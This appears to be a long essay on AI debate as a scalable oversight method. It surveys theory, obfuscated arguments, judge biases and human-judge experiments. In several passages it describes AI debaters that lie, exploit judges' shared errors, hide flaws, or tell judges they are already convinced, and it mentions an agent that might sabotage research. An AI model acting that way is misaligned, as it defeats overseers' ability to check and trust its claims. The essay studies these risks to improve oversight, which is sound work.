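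The journalists reported that Ford had lost, but they also pointed out a real mistake. Their first question to his staff after the debate was whether there were Soviet troops in Poland, and anyone who remembered those troops could see what was wrong with his answer. The coverage was partly competent criticism, which made a wrong claim more likely to be exposed. The polls can't show how much of the shift came from learning about the mistake and how much from hearing that Ford had lost.

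The first debate, two weeks earlier, better shows what a verdict does to an audience when there is no famous blunder to report. For Market Opinion Research's *U.S. National Re-Contact Study* (1976), pollsters interviewed 266 people that night and the next day, then another 492 three to five days after the debate.

| First debate, 1976 | Night of the debate and next day | Three to five days later |
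|---|---|---|
| Ford did the better job | 33% | 33% |
| Carter did the better job | 23% | 23% |
| The media say Ford won | 27% | 45% |
| The media say Carter won | 13% | 9% |

Many more people came to believe that the media had declared Ford the winner, but their own verdicts didn't change at all. Samples of this size could have missed a change of up to about seven points, and some people in the first group had already had a day to hear commentary. Still, if people had generally adopted the media's verdict, Ford's lead should have grown.

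Langer Research, an American polling firm, describes a case that points the other way. Right after the first presidential debate of 1992, 24% of viewers said that the independent candidate Ross Perot had won. By the next night, after positive reviews of his performance, the figure was 37%. But the second poll also included people who had only heard or read about the debate, and who may have relied mainly on the reviews. Langer Research also warns that the shift may partly reflect the difficulty of polling people immediately after a debate.

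A verdict on who won may also have little effect on what people do. After the second Ford–Carter debate, Market Opinion Research found Ford ahead by 45% to 44% in voting intentions. After the first, the candidates were tied at 45%. Cheney thought the Eastern Europe remark mattered more to the press than to the public and didn't decide the election. Voters had many other reasons to prefer one candidate, whereas the reader of a bridge thread may have only the apparent winner to judge by.

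### Whether a debater's confidence carries information

The engineer may be announcing victory because he believes he has won. His belief is evidence that his design is sound if engineers with sound designs are more likely to hold it than engineers with flawed ones. If 90% of engineers with sound designs are confident, compared with 30% of those with flawed designs, his confidence triples the odds that his design is sound, which raises a reader's estimate from 50% to 75%. If 80% of engineers with flawed designs are confident, it raises that estimate from 50% to only 53%.

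The gap should be wider when someone will eventually discover the speaker's mistakes. If the city is going to test the weld and publish the result, an engineer with doubts has a good reason to admit them now. If nobody will ever check, admitting doubt may lose him the contract, while claiming certainty carries no risk. The threat of discovery discourages bluffing, but it does little about engineers who are sincerely overconfident.

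Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested whether language models can tell how well they are doing in a debate. They ran 60 debates among ten models available in early 2025, on six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech, and in the rebuttal each model had to quote the claim it was attacking. After each speech, the models privately estimated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should average 50%.

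The models' average estimate of their own chance of winning was 72.9% after the opening speeches, before either model had seen its opponent's case. It rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the final speeches. When they made their last estimate, the models had read their opponents' opening and rebuttal speeches but not the final ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves more than a 75% chance.

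Prasad and Nguyen had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable, to rule out the possibility that some models were confident because they correctly believed they were stronger. Average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50% and rose to 57.1%.

Bluffing doesn't seem to explain the results either, since the models' opponents couldn't see their estimates. In a version where both copies could see each other's estimates, the average rose from 63.5% to 74.2%, almost the same as in private. Readers may therefore learn less from an engineer's sincerity than they would expect.

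An overconfident debater can still provide useful information if it is more confident when it is winning. Models that put their chance of winning at 90% in debates they won and 76% in debates they lost would be badly calibrated, but an observer could use the difference to help predict the winner. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't test this properly because they had no reliable way to decide who had won. Different AI judges disagreed about the same debate, and the same judge sometimes gave different verdicts on identical transcripts.

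But their figures do limit how much evidence a confident claim could provide. If both sides gave themselves more than a 75% chance of winning in 61.7% of the debates, then losers must have done so at least 61.7% of the time, however the judges ruled. Even if every winner did so too, the likelihood ratio couldn't exceed 1/0.617, or 1.62. Hearing one debater claim such a chance should therefore raise an observer's confidence that it will win from 50% to at most 62%. It should raise the observer's confidence that the debater is right by even less, unless the judge is perfect.

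Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied much more than the models' did, so they could have more closely reflected how each debate was going.

One remedy was to ask the models to think through why each side might win. Their average confidence then rose only from 67.0% to 70.1% during the debate, but they were still far too confident from the start. Newer models may estimate their chances more accurately, though training a model to win debates could also reward it for sounding certain, and some models have learned to tell the judge that it is already convinced.

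### The effort of answering

It takes the engineer a few seconds to write that he has answered every objection. A critic needs only one unanswered objection to prove him wrong, but finding it can take much longer. Suppose he has posted twenty replies, one of them is wrong, and nothing indicates which. A critic who checks them in random order will have to check 10.5 on average to find it. At two hours each, that is 21 hours, and she then has to explain the problem to readers who don't know what a stress range is. Confirming that his announcement was true would require checking all twenty.

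The difference in length can be much smaller when the false claim is simple. In an experiment on vaccination, a speaker took 108 words to argue that nobody should have to accept a vaccine that isn't 100% safe. The reply was about one and a half times as long, at 166 words. It pointed out that no medical product is perfectly safe, then described how laboratories monitor the vaccine. But the audience has to take a reply that short on trust, because 166 words can't contain the safety data.

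People who already favour the other side may also need longer explanations. Cheney reports that in the first 1976 debate, Ford's brief answers did little to move panel members who leaned towards Carter, while fuller explanations moved them considerably. Ford's campaign had thought that short, punchy answers were sometimes better, and it changed its advice. This was one panel watching one debate, but it suggests that a slogan can satisfy the engineer's supporters, while a critic trying to win them over has to explain her reasoning.

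The critic doesn't always have to do the work of refuting a claim. Ford's remark took only a few seconds, but his campaign spent several days clarifying it, and journalists did much of the work of refuting it for Carter. The engineer risks little by boasting, partly because nobody is likely to pursue the boast in the same way.

Correcting a false claim may not fully undo its effect. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, reports changes in belief in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. Misinformation moved beliefs by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, and debunking it moved them by 1.14 to 1.33. After debunking, the misinformation still had an effect of 0.75 to 1.06. Corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the misinformation, so a reader who has spent an evening defending the engineer in the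 comments may be harder to correct than one who only read his announcement.

### The cost of silence

Critics might decide that a false claim isn't worth answering, especially if they fear that a public argument will make it look respectable. In six online experiments, 1,773 people in Germany and the United States heard or read a speaker's argument against vaccination or against action on climate change. Some got no reply to the argument, while others got one from an advocate for science, who gave the relevant facts, exposed a misleading technique the speaker had used, or did both. The experimenters measured people's attitudes and intentions before and after.

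Silence was the worst response, leaving attitudes and intentions about half a standard deviation worse than when an advocate was present. Giving the facts and exposing the technique both helped, but doing both was not clearly better than doing either one. Replies did not backfire, even among American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines, the two groups that the speaker influenced most. But even after a reply, people still tended to be less favourable to vaccination than they had been at the start.

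These experiments are good evidence that replying works, but they can't show that it works because the reply is correct. The vaccine was for an invented disease called dysomeria, so participants couldn't check what either speaker said about it. The experimenters also didn't test a case where the first speaker was right and the advocate was wrong, so a false reply might have worked equally well.

### More persuasive AI and less accurate claims

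AI systems can produce far more replies than any engineer could. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 participants, on what makes such systems persuasive. The researchers had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

Further training after a model's initial training raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions did so by as much as 27%. These methods mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the individual. They seem to work by getting models to find and use information quickly. Where they made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

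Someone who chooses between models by how convincing they are may end up with the less accurate one. This doesn't mean that any particular persuasive argument is probably false. Hackenburg and colleagues compared ways of building and instructing models, and a model can also persuade people by telling them something true and important.

The participants were also talking to one AI system, with no opponent to catch its errors. But even in a debate, a model that persuades people with many facts leaves its opponent many to check. If the model makes twelve claims in a turn and its opponent has room to answer three, the judge has to decide how to treat the nine unanswered claims.

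## What the theory of AI debate guarantees, and on what assumptions

Competitive debaters lose points for every argument they leave unanswered, which helps an opponent who makes twelve claims in one turn. Irving and colleagues wanted judges of AI debates to instead award the win to a debater who shows that even one of the opponent's claims is false. They accept that judges may find this unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice refutes the weak one, the judge may still believe the moving one.

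The rule matters because the theory of debate relies on the opponent finding a single decisive flaw. In a debate, a capable critic is almost certain to study the argument and speak up, which are two of the steps that determine the chance of exposure, s. For the fatigue specialist, this would raise s from 0.05 to 0.2. With the false refutation rate, f, still at 0.02, the likelihood ratio would be 0.98/0.8, or about 1.23, so the design's survival would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 55% instead of 51%.

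Any further improvement must come from the opponent's ability to find the flaw and the judge's ability to recognise it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge sees that it is one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes debates in which the loser correctly named the flaw but the judge, an AI model, missed it.

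### How a dispute narrows to one checkable claim

For their main theoretical result, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a program can answer only fairly easy questions. It can settle harder ones if a powerful AI, Alice, gives it something to check, much as you can check a completed sudoku that you could never have solved. Adding an opponent, Bob, lets the program settle even harder questions, because Alice now wins only if her claim stands up to every reply he could make. Each extra turn in the debate increases the difficulty of the questions the program can settle.

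If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, the program can judge any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include counting an exponentially large collection of objects and finding the best move in Go, if the game has a maximum length.

The proof uses a textbook theorem that any yes-or-no question in PSPACE can be turned into a game in which two players take turns and the result is easy to check. Alice moves first and argues for yes, while Bob argues for no. If the answer is yes, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and otherwise Bob can win whatever she does. So when both play perfectly, the player arguing for the correct answer wins.

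Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Her counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false, and Bob points to it. She then has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it |
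|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | The judge checks whether 9 is prime |

The judge does four additions and one check. A range of a million numbers would take 20 rounds, but still only one check at the end. If Alice had started with the true count, she could have given true counts throughout, and Bob would have had no false count to point to.

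If Bob plays perfectly, he wins this game exactly when the count is wrong, so his failure to win would show that the count is right. But to play perfectly he has to know the true count for every range, which is easy for 16 numbers. For all numbers of up to 2,000 binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take far more computation than any machine could perform. Their theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

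With debaters that powerful, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob gives the position of a step he says is wrong. The judge reads that position, the step's result and its two inputs, which total 23 bits for a computation with a million steps and 33 bits for one with a billion. More generally, the paper proves that for any problem an efficient debate can settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The method saves the judge time but doesn't help Bob find the error, and the proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake.

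It is less clear that narrowing a dispute works for people. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is on page 1,729. The judge might still be able to check that step, because people can sometimes see that a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing what every word means. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. They also point out that many judgements combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows one.

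The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts had already analysed a similar problem in 1986, in which a decision-maker relies on interested parties for information. The parties can withhold facts, but they can't lie, because others can verify whatever they state. If their interests are sufficiently opposed, one side has reason to reveal whatever the other would like to hide, so even a naive decision-maker can reach the right decision. A sophisticated decision-maker may not need competition between the parties, since they can assume the worst about anything a party leaves out.

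AI debaters can lie, so debate needs the narrowing procedure to turn a claim the judge can't verify into one the judge can. But in both cases, the opposing party must have the relevant facts. A rival engineer will mention the bad weld if she knows about it, but she has nothing to reveal if she only suspects that something is wrong.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, so the researchers kept changing the rules. One problem was overconfidence. If a claim is 98% likely to be true, a debater who calls it 99.99% likely will look better than an honest opponent 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities rather than on how often they won.

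Barnes and Christiano found no rule that would stop obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can tell which step is wrong. Their example is RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two primes. An honest debater can show that it isn't prime by using a test that doesn't require finding its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but saying which one would require knowing roughly how large the factors are, which is much harder than showing that they exist.

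The dishonest debater can give the same reply to the honest proof, insisting that it contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. But they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they saw no reliable way to tell those from honest ones. To build one, the debater supports a false answer with a plausible claim that has about an even chance of being true, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. The debater ends up with many plausible claims, some of them false, and doesn't know which.

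Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false, and the judge has time to check ten. If the opponent can name the false step, the judge needs only one check to confirm it. If nobody can locate it, ten random checks will find it 1% of the time. Surviving the debate then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, which raises the judge's confidence that the argument is correct from 50% to 50.3%, even if the opponent is capable, has read everything and badly wants to win.

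Some long arguments hold even if some of their steps are false. Suppose the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument could be wrong only if at least 100 steps were false. If the conclusion were wrong, ten random checks would find a false step at least 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may be able to trust only arguments like this, or ones short enough to search. They believe that many important decisions can't rest on either kind.

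This problem affects honest debaters too. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments, each of which had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. The largest disagreement over the probability of any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. This difference matters because 30 independent claims that are each 96% likely have only a 29% chance of all being true. A judge would therefore need to distinguish near certainty from 96%, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to expect.

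Experts also know many things they can't prove to a layperson in small steps. After looking at hundreds of welds, the fatigue specialist may be 90% sure that this one will crack. If she has to justify that instinct from first principles, her argument may become too long for even her to spot the mistakes in it.

### Writing out the whole argument

One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to require Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all 1,000 steps and names the false one, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater then needs a manageable amount of computing power, even against a liar with an unlimited amount. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

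Their model treats human judgement as a black box that the debaters and the judge can consult. Well-known theorems allow a weak computer to check the work of a single powerful one, but they require a precisely defined task and fail when the answer depends on a black box. Competition between debaters avoids this problem, which is one reason to use two. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for protocols that could use only one AI to handle questions that depend on human judgement.

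People's judgements also vary, so Alice has to predict them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters. The debate can rely on few human judgements only if small errors in her predictions don't add up to a different conclusion. If the conclusion becomes twice as sensitive to such errors, the debate needs about four times as many judgements.

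This protocol solves the problem of the hidden step only if a complete argument exists and Alice can produce it. For a large computer program, she would have to explain how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very powerful AI systems may reach conclusions that have no human-checkable argument of reasonable length.

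### Putting probabilities on the doubtful steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Alice skip steps again but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true, not find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

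Suppose Alice divides the 1,000-step argument into ten parts, each with ten sections of ten steps. Bob is sure that exactly one step is false, but neither of them knows which. He can consistently reject the conclusion and still give each part a 90% chance of being sound, since he expects only one of the ten to be bad. When Alice chooses a part, he gives each of its sections a 99% chance of being sound, and when she chooses a section, he gives each of its steps a 99.9% chance of being true.

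Alice earns points only by predicting the direction of Bob's errors. If his estimate of 90% is accurate and she says it is too low, she gains a little nine times in ten and loses a lot the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. An obfuscated argument no longer helps her, because she needs to know where the flaw is too.

The drawback is that Bob can also express slight doubts about every part of a true argument. An honest Alice can overcome this only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most of them do. A 5% doubt about each study can create at most a 20% doubt about her claim. If her argument instead had ten steps that all had to be right, a 5% doubt about each could create a 50% doubt about the conclusion.

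The protocol will reject a true argument that lacks this stability because it can't distinguish the argument from a false one. Rejecting false arguments doesn't require stability, so when stability is missing, the protocol errs by rejecting too much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which tend to depend on every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. An argument that a bridge is safe would probably need both.

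The guarantee holds on average over many questions. Suppose arguments have three levels and are as stable as the one about the drug. The theorem then guarantees that Alice answers at least 95% of questions correctly only if, for all but about one question in 25,000, she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it. Training must also get extremely close to the ideal outcome. Debate might work under looser conditions, but this proof doesn't show that it would.

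The main theorem in the paper's first version, from June 2025, was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version is from July 2026.

### Whether training reaches the ideal outcome

These theorems assume that the debaters already play well, which training might not achieve. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, so one can start lying again and win. An answer that survived a debate at that point would have faced an opponent that could no longer expose a lie.

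*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports an attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate. The experiments used small open models, with one to eight billion parameters, and comprehension questions about long passages. More capable commercial models judged the final subclaims. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. Larger models didn't clearly do better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave almost every claim a probability near 50%, even though it could see the passage.

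Guan and Hou don't think their results refute the theory. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives and how models learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. But they tested only small models, so they can't really rule that explanation out. A prover that can't break a claim into relevant parts isn't making the kind of argument the theorem covers. They also trained the estimator to match the commercial models' verdicts, whereas the protocol rewards it for beating the prover, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. Still, the experiment shows that a model won't necessarily learn the intended strategy just because the rules reward it.

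### When the judge is wrong in a consistent direction

Many people think 91 is prime, although it is 7 times 13. If the judge in the counting game makes this mistake, Alice can add one to the true count of primes in any range that includes 91, however large. She can defend her answer until the dispute narrows to whether 91 is prime, and the judge will then side with her. Narrowing a dispute to one question saves the judge a lot of work, but it also lets one wrong answer decide the whole debate.

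Asking several judges helps when their mistakes are random, but not when they all make the same mistake, such as believing that 91 is prime. Training gives debaters an incentive to seek out questions where judges share a mistake. The theorems mostly don't address this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow people's answers to vary in the 2023 protocol, but leave open what happens if some of those answers are wrong.

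Suppose a judge is wrong about at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which ones. A debate could allow for this by letting Bob overrule the judge on any 1% of questions. Alice would then win only if her argument held up no matter which questions the judge was wrong about. But this depends on the 1% limit holding for the questions asked in debates. A judge who is wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask could be wrong about most of the strange questions that trained debaters come up with.

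The allowance might also let Bob win when Alice is right. The questions that bear on one particular weld make up far less than 1% of all the questions a judge could face, so Bob could overrule the judge on every one of them, and Alice would lose even if the weld were sound. Developers could set the allowance by trial and error, raising it until debates stop producing useful answers and then lowering it a little. That would keep the system useful, but it wouldn't show that the judge's real error rate was below the allowance.

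Another option is to use a jury. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk, according to Carro and colleagues, who have since tested the idea. If five jurors are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority will be right 84% of the time. But five jurors who all share the same misconceptions are no better than one.

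A jury can even do worse than a single juror. If a debater finds a question that each juror has only a 40% chance of answering correctly, a majority of five independent jurors will be right only 32% of the time. Diversity helps mainly by making such questions harder to find. So an average score on ordinary questions isn't enough to show that a jury is reliable. Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial to know how a jury does in the worst case, on the claims that a dishonest debater could steer it towards.

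### Where the judge enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and colleagues (2025), outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage that research. The argument rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate means being mostly honest, the agent will stay honest while in use, and the company can tolerate some errors.

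The claim that being good at debate means being honest depends most on the judge. If judges consistently reward a certain falsehood, a better debater will tell it more often. Tests showing that the agent wins debates would then be no evidence that it is honest on that subject. The company would need separate evidence about the judges, such as how well they do when skilled debaters pick questions with known answers to try to mislead them.

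Consistent errors also make it harder to claim that the company can tolerate some mistakes. If the agent is wrong about a random 5% of its research questions, the company will waste some time and probably notice the errors. But if the agent is always wrong about the same 5%, and those are the questions about whether the next model is safe, the company may not be able to recover.

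## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

A company that relies on debate needs to know how often its judges are wrong, and in which direction. Researchers have been measuring this with human judges since 2022. Across experiments, the judges' accuracy has ranged from about chance to almost 90%.

### What hiding the text does

In the earliest experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one-turn and two-turn debates didn't make judges more accurate on hard reading-comprehension questions, as Carro and colleagues recount. Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judge completely, allowed longer exchanges and let the debaters show verified quotations. Their debaters were people, and their judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in a similar set-up. Their human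 judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

Debate helps judges in these experiments both because the debaters criticize each other's arguments and because they look things up for the judge. Comparing debate with consultancy partly separates these two effects, since a consultant can also quote the story. But a consultant defending the wrong answer will leave out passages that an opponent would quote, so some of the ten-point difference still comes from access to the text.

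### Debates with nothing hidden

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and nuclear fusion. They relied on this lack of knowledge instead of hiding text from the judges. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 participants were split across five conditions, and each judged one case.

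One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable. The first debater pointed to Concorde. The second replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This reply is logically valid, and a judge who has never heard of Concorde can't tell that its premise is false.

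Each person chose a statement before and after reading. In the main debate condition, which had 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. In the consultancy condition, which had 80 people, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance. Yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate.

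The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, and people who are partly guessing tend to score closer to the average when they guess again. The groups' final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Two further groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Across all three debate groups, 324 judges in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% before any discussion, which is a smaller but much more reliable gain.

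In another condition, people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. The result isn't statistically distinguishable from guessing. If it held up, it would be encouraging, because it would mean that people had learned something about the topic instead of just picking a winner.

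The questions have weaknesses too. The team wrote the statements without having experts verify them, and at least one supposedly true statement, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is somewhat exaggerated. The questions were about simple facts and involved no long chain of reasoning in which an error could go unnoticed.

### How often the winner is wrong

If judges are right 57.6% of the time, the winning answer is wrong 42.4% of the time, or in 39 of the 92 cases. In the terms used for the bridge, a wrong answer loses with probability s = 0.576, and a right answer loses with probability f = 0.424. The likelihood ratio is 0.576/0.424, or 1.36. Someone who thought an answer had a 10% chance of being right should raise that to about 13% after learning that it won.

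This assumes that everyone is equally likely to be misled, which isn't true. Before the experiment, Carro and colleagues asked people about the general topic, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and included roughly equal numbers of people who were right and people who were wrong. Accuracy on the specific question rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the right general belief, and from 20% to 44.4% among those with the wrong one. The second group improved far more but still chose the false answer more often than not.

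The 57.6% figure therefore depends on the share of judges who held the wrong general belief. If that share had been nine in ten, the same rates would have given an overall accuracy of 47%, and debate would have rewarded the false answer more often than the true one. Questions on which most people start out wrong are among those where we most need help from AI.

Confident verdicts were more reliable. Among people who had read a debate, those who put their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the judges. A developer could use only these verdicts, but would have to run nearly four debates to get each one.

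### Judges with strong beliefs

Rahman and colleagues studied COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings, using 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges had mainstream views about the disease and half had sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides using reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

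Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% to 60.0%). Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and only 4.7 for sceptics, and that the second figure was not statistically significant. Debate improved both groups by about seven points, however, so this gap doesn't show that debate works mainly on people who already trust scientists. The gap arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical ones somewhat more accurate.

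A lone consultant often talked mainstream judges out of correct answers. When these judges started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 39.5% were still right at the end, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Among mainstream judges overall, a correct answer became incorrect in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Having an opponent seems to have helped mostly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers.

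Debate also made people's confidence more realistic, though they were still overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. The consultancy judges would have scored better, at 0.25, by always answering 50%.

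### Whether debate beats believing the model

In all these comparisons, consultancy looks bad partly because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In ordinary use, people know that a model's answer is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias* (2026).

The participants were 106 British freelancers, who saw 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. With each question they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and they spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also had a list of questions, written by GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.

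The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, people without it 74%, and the model 75%. After roughly 16 hours of research each, the freelancers did about as well as they would have by believing the model.

The research also made them more confident in the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Their explanations suggest why. One person, who had found nothing that specifically disputed the answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." This person inferred that the answer was correct because it had survived a search, but the search had little chance of exposing an error. Experts who reviewed the suggested questions for the cases where the model was wrong thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

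Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what you already believe. It matters for debate because a judge will often know, or guess, which answer the AI system prefers. Most experiments avoid this by assigning the sides, so the judge can't tell which answer the system prefers.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer first version of the same paper, reports a preliminary experiment that was closer to debate. In it, 192 people each chatted with GPT-3.5 about four questions, and half of them first read one argument for each of the two answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who hadn't read the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model, and those who had were right 73% of the time. The two groups' overall scores didn't differ significantly.

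The arguments did help when the model's own answer was wrong. But people who had read both sides moved less towards the model's answer in general, which makes them less accurate when the model is right. The team hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is more a reason to run another experiment than a finding. It does fit what Rahman and colleagues saw, since in both cases a second argument made people harder to sway.

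Earlier results had been more hopeful. Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that on factual questions, people who ended up right had sent the model fewer messages, 4.5 on average against 5.6. This might be because harder questions take longer. But people may also have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't, which would do better than either alone without anyone checking the model's answers. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

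Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. Data from Carro and colleagues show how hard open consultancy can be to beat. GPT-5.2 answered 85% of their questions correctly before seeing any debate. A person who copied its answers would have done far better than the people who read debates between two copies of a stronger model. Someone who suspects the model of lying can't rely on copying its answers, and that suspicion is the reason to hold a debate. But when the model is honest, people who use debate to protect against lying currently give up a lot of accuracy.

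### More than one judge

Carro and colleagues got the best human results in their experiment by combining judges. They sorted people who had separately read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority verdict. These verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the accuracy after the debate to 65.3%.

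These juries were simulated by grouping existing answers. The improvement is about what you would expect, since three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time will produce a correct majority 63% of the time. Weighting the answers by confidence raised the number of correct juries by a further two out of 72.

Talking to one another did not make people more accurate. In one condition, small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person talked to two language models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. The group result gives a developer paying for judges a reason to collect separate verdicts rather than have the judges discuss the debate.

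### The same debates before weaker models

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to language models weaker than the debater. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and three other commercial models didn't change significantly. The smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

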